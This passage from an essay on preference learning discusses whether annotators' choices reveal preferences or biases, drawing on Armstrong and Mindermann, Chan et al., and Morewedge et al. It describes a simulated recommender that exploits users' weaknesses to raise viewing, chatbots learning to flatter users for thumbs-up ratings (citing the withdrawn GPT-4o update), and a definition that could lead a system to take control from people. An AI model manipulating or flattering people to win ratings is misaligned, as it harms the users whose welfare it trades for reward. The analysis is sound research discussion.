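The judge also has access to the text but not to the circumstances in which the annotator read it. It may detect a fallacy in an answer, but it can't detect that the annotator chose the left-hand response out of habit or had just seen a suggested label. A record of what was on the screen would be more useful for these biases than a more capable judge. If the judge misclassifies an unusual taste as a bias, lowering the weight of those labels has the same drawback as the consistency filters described earlier, which may remove lenient people along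 with careless ones.

### Why choices alone can't separate preferences from biases

Correcting for a bias requires a view of what the person would have chosen without it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can infer this from behaviour alone, however much of it they observe. Their argument applies to people acting in any environment, including annotators. If an annotator usually picks the more flattering response, then by their argument the choices alone can't show whether the annotator prefers flattery or is biased by it.

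A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns those wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part her planner, which includes her reasoning, habits and biases.

Many combinations of preferences and planner, the process that turns preferences into choices, produce the same behaviour. A rater who picks flattering responses may want flattery and choose it rationally. She may hate flattery but have a planner that always picks what she wants least. Or she may have no preferences and pick flattering responses automatically. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a suitable planner can reconcile any set of preferences with any behaviour.

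More observations don't help. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation couldn't tell these combinations apart from her behavior, because each one predicts all of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails too. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An explanation in which a person wants to do exactly what she does is barely longer than a description of her behaviour. Reversing all her wants and making her planner pursue the opposite of what she wants also adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

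They conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. People make such assumptions all the time, for instance when they take a red-faced man shouting insults to be angry.

The premises about behaviour are hard to dispute, since the proof is only a few lines long. The premise about simplicity is less secure, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also only conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. However, the reversed account is about as short as the realistic one in any ordinary language, so we still can't tell from simplicity whether she loves or hates flattery.

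Correction is still possible. A developer who randomises the position of responses can measure any preference for the one on the left. Calling this preference a bias assumes that nobody cares which side a good answer appears on, and hardly anyone would disagree. The developer can measure the effect of flattery just as precisely by varying the text, but some people do want a warm answer, and he can't tell from the measurement whether they are making a mistake.

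The film ratings raise the same issue. An experiment with altered predictions can show that a viewer gives the displayed number 30% of the weight. To conclude that her real opinion is 3 rather than 3.43, the developer must also assume that the prediction should not count once she has seen the film.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing with great confidence. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both of these opposite motives. If we could see that she based her decision on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money, though we would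 still be relying on our interpretation of her thinking.

### When knowing a bias helps

People's mistakes can be informative if a developer knows how people go wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled several kinds of irrationality by changing the equation for optimal sequential decisions. They showed that a robot with a correct model of a person's irrationality can sometimes learn more about what that person wants than it could if the person were perfectly rational.

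If annotators comparing two AI responses were perfectly rational, they would all pick A whether it was half a point or three points better, so their choices would reveal only which response was better. With β = 1, they pick A 62% of the time when it is half a point better and 95% of the time when it is three points better, so the percentage also reveals the size of the gap. A known bias can be just as useful. Suppose an annotator makes no random errors but treats the left-hand response as 1.5 points better than it is. If she picks A when it is on the right, A must be more than 1.5 points better.

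Chan and colleagues stress that the model of the person has to be correct. If a developer assumes that the viewer follows displayed predictions when she ignores them, he will change a correct 3.43 into a 3. Their result therefore shows that a good model is worth having, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who ask where a correct model could come from.

One way to get part of such a model is to learn the rules people use to compare options. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions about who should receive a kidney. Its models first apply a learned rule to each feature of a patient, then combine the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley–Terry. They predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier models, and people can read the learned rules.

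Readable rules make it easier to discuss whether people's choices reflect their values or a mental shortcut. Suppose a model learns that people deciding who gets a kidney ignore age differences of less than five years. They may think such small differences shouldn't affect the decision, or they may ignore them to save effort. Both explanations predict the same choices, but a hospital would want to keep the rule in the first case and perhaps not in the second. Asking people about the rule directly would give the hospital some evidence about which explanation is right.

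### A recommender that exploits what it knows

A system that models people's biases can also exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that offers a user one of 1,000 videos each day. Each video has five features related to what people value, such as its genre and story, and five related to their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The simulated users differ in how much each feature appeals to them.

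The chance that a user watches a video to the end is exp(−V − W), where V is the squared distance between the video and her values, and W is the squared distance between the video and her weaknesses. She gains 10 − 100V from watching it rather than doing something else, so a video with V above 0.1 leaves her worse off, however close it is to her weaknesses.

Suppose one video has V = 0.05 and W = 0.6. She would gain 5 from watching it, but has only a 52% chance of finishing it. Another has V = 0.15 and W = 0.1, so she would lose 5 from watching it, but has a 78% chance of finishing it. A recommender optimized to get videos watched will offer the second.

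When the recommender knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing, users finished about 77% of the videos and ended up worse off, with an average score of about −2.4. When it chose the videos that best matched their values, they finished only about 46%, but their average score was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that started with partial knowledge. One that knew only users' values harmed them least at first, while one that knew only their weaknesses at first exploited them as much as it could.

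They conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that learning values directly is better than deducing them from behaviour and a model of biases. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion. Whatever they knew at the start, all the systems that maximised viewing moved towards the same harmful recommendations as they learned from what people watched. Withholding information about people's weaknesses delayed the harm, but only a different goal prevented it. The result also follows partly from the assumption that users gain nothing from indulging a weakness, though some people enjoy a cliffhanger.

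Their warning still applies to attempts to correct feedback. A developer who has measured how much flattery raises ratings could use the estimate to discount flattery in a reward model, or to make a chatbot more popular by having it flatter users. Training a chatbot to maximise thumbs-up ratings may also teach it to flatter, even if nobody has measured the effect. Gorman and Armstrong cite a real case in which people clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the service worse.

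### Who decides what a person really prefers

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal through their behaviour from their normative preferences, which are what they would rationally prefer. Netflix users, for example, tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lowbrow ones. A system that learns only from viewing will infer that they want the lowbrow ones. Circumstances can also distort what a system infers. People save more for retirement if the money comes out of future raises rather than present income, so an algorithm would infer a different attitude to saving from each scheme.

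Experiments can help identify habits that people might not endorse. Morewedge and colleagues describe one in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being, and when they were free to return, they used Facebook 22% less than before. This suggests part of their earlier use was habit.

Morewedge and colleagues recommend running audits, observing behaviour over longer periods, and combining it with what people say they want. They don't think stated preferences can replace behaviour, because people often can't explain their intuitive choices. When the two disagree, somebody still has to decide which to follow. A watch list full of serious films may show what a person values on reflection, or it may show who she would like to be, even though she prefers comedies after work.

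Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an LLM decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This defence is good for the Linda problem, where the error is logical and most people could probably see it once someone explained it. It is weaker when experts disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of them.

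Leaving people alone doesn't always avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding someone's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. By this definition, failing to correct her mistakes also counts as overriding her, so a system that follows it strictly has a reason to take control away from anyone who isn't perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. Most people would accept some bad decisions in order to make their own, and a system that considers only the quality of the decisions will not account for this preference.

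The objection has less force for paid annotators than for users. A developer who rejects an annotator's label under a published guideline isn't interfering with how she runs her life, because she is judging on behalf of other people, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up is saying what he wants for himself. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it went against ratings from users who had liked the flattery. It had good reasons, but they were based on users' welfare rather than their ratings.

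Before reducing the weight of a label that a judge has flagged, a developer could show the annotator both responses again, explain the suspected mistake and let her keep or change her answer. She might defer to the warning, so the developer should also attach false warnings to some randomly chosen labels that the judge considered sound. If annotators change the sound answers about as often as the flagged ones, the developer should keep their original answers, because they would be deferring to the warnings.
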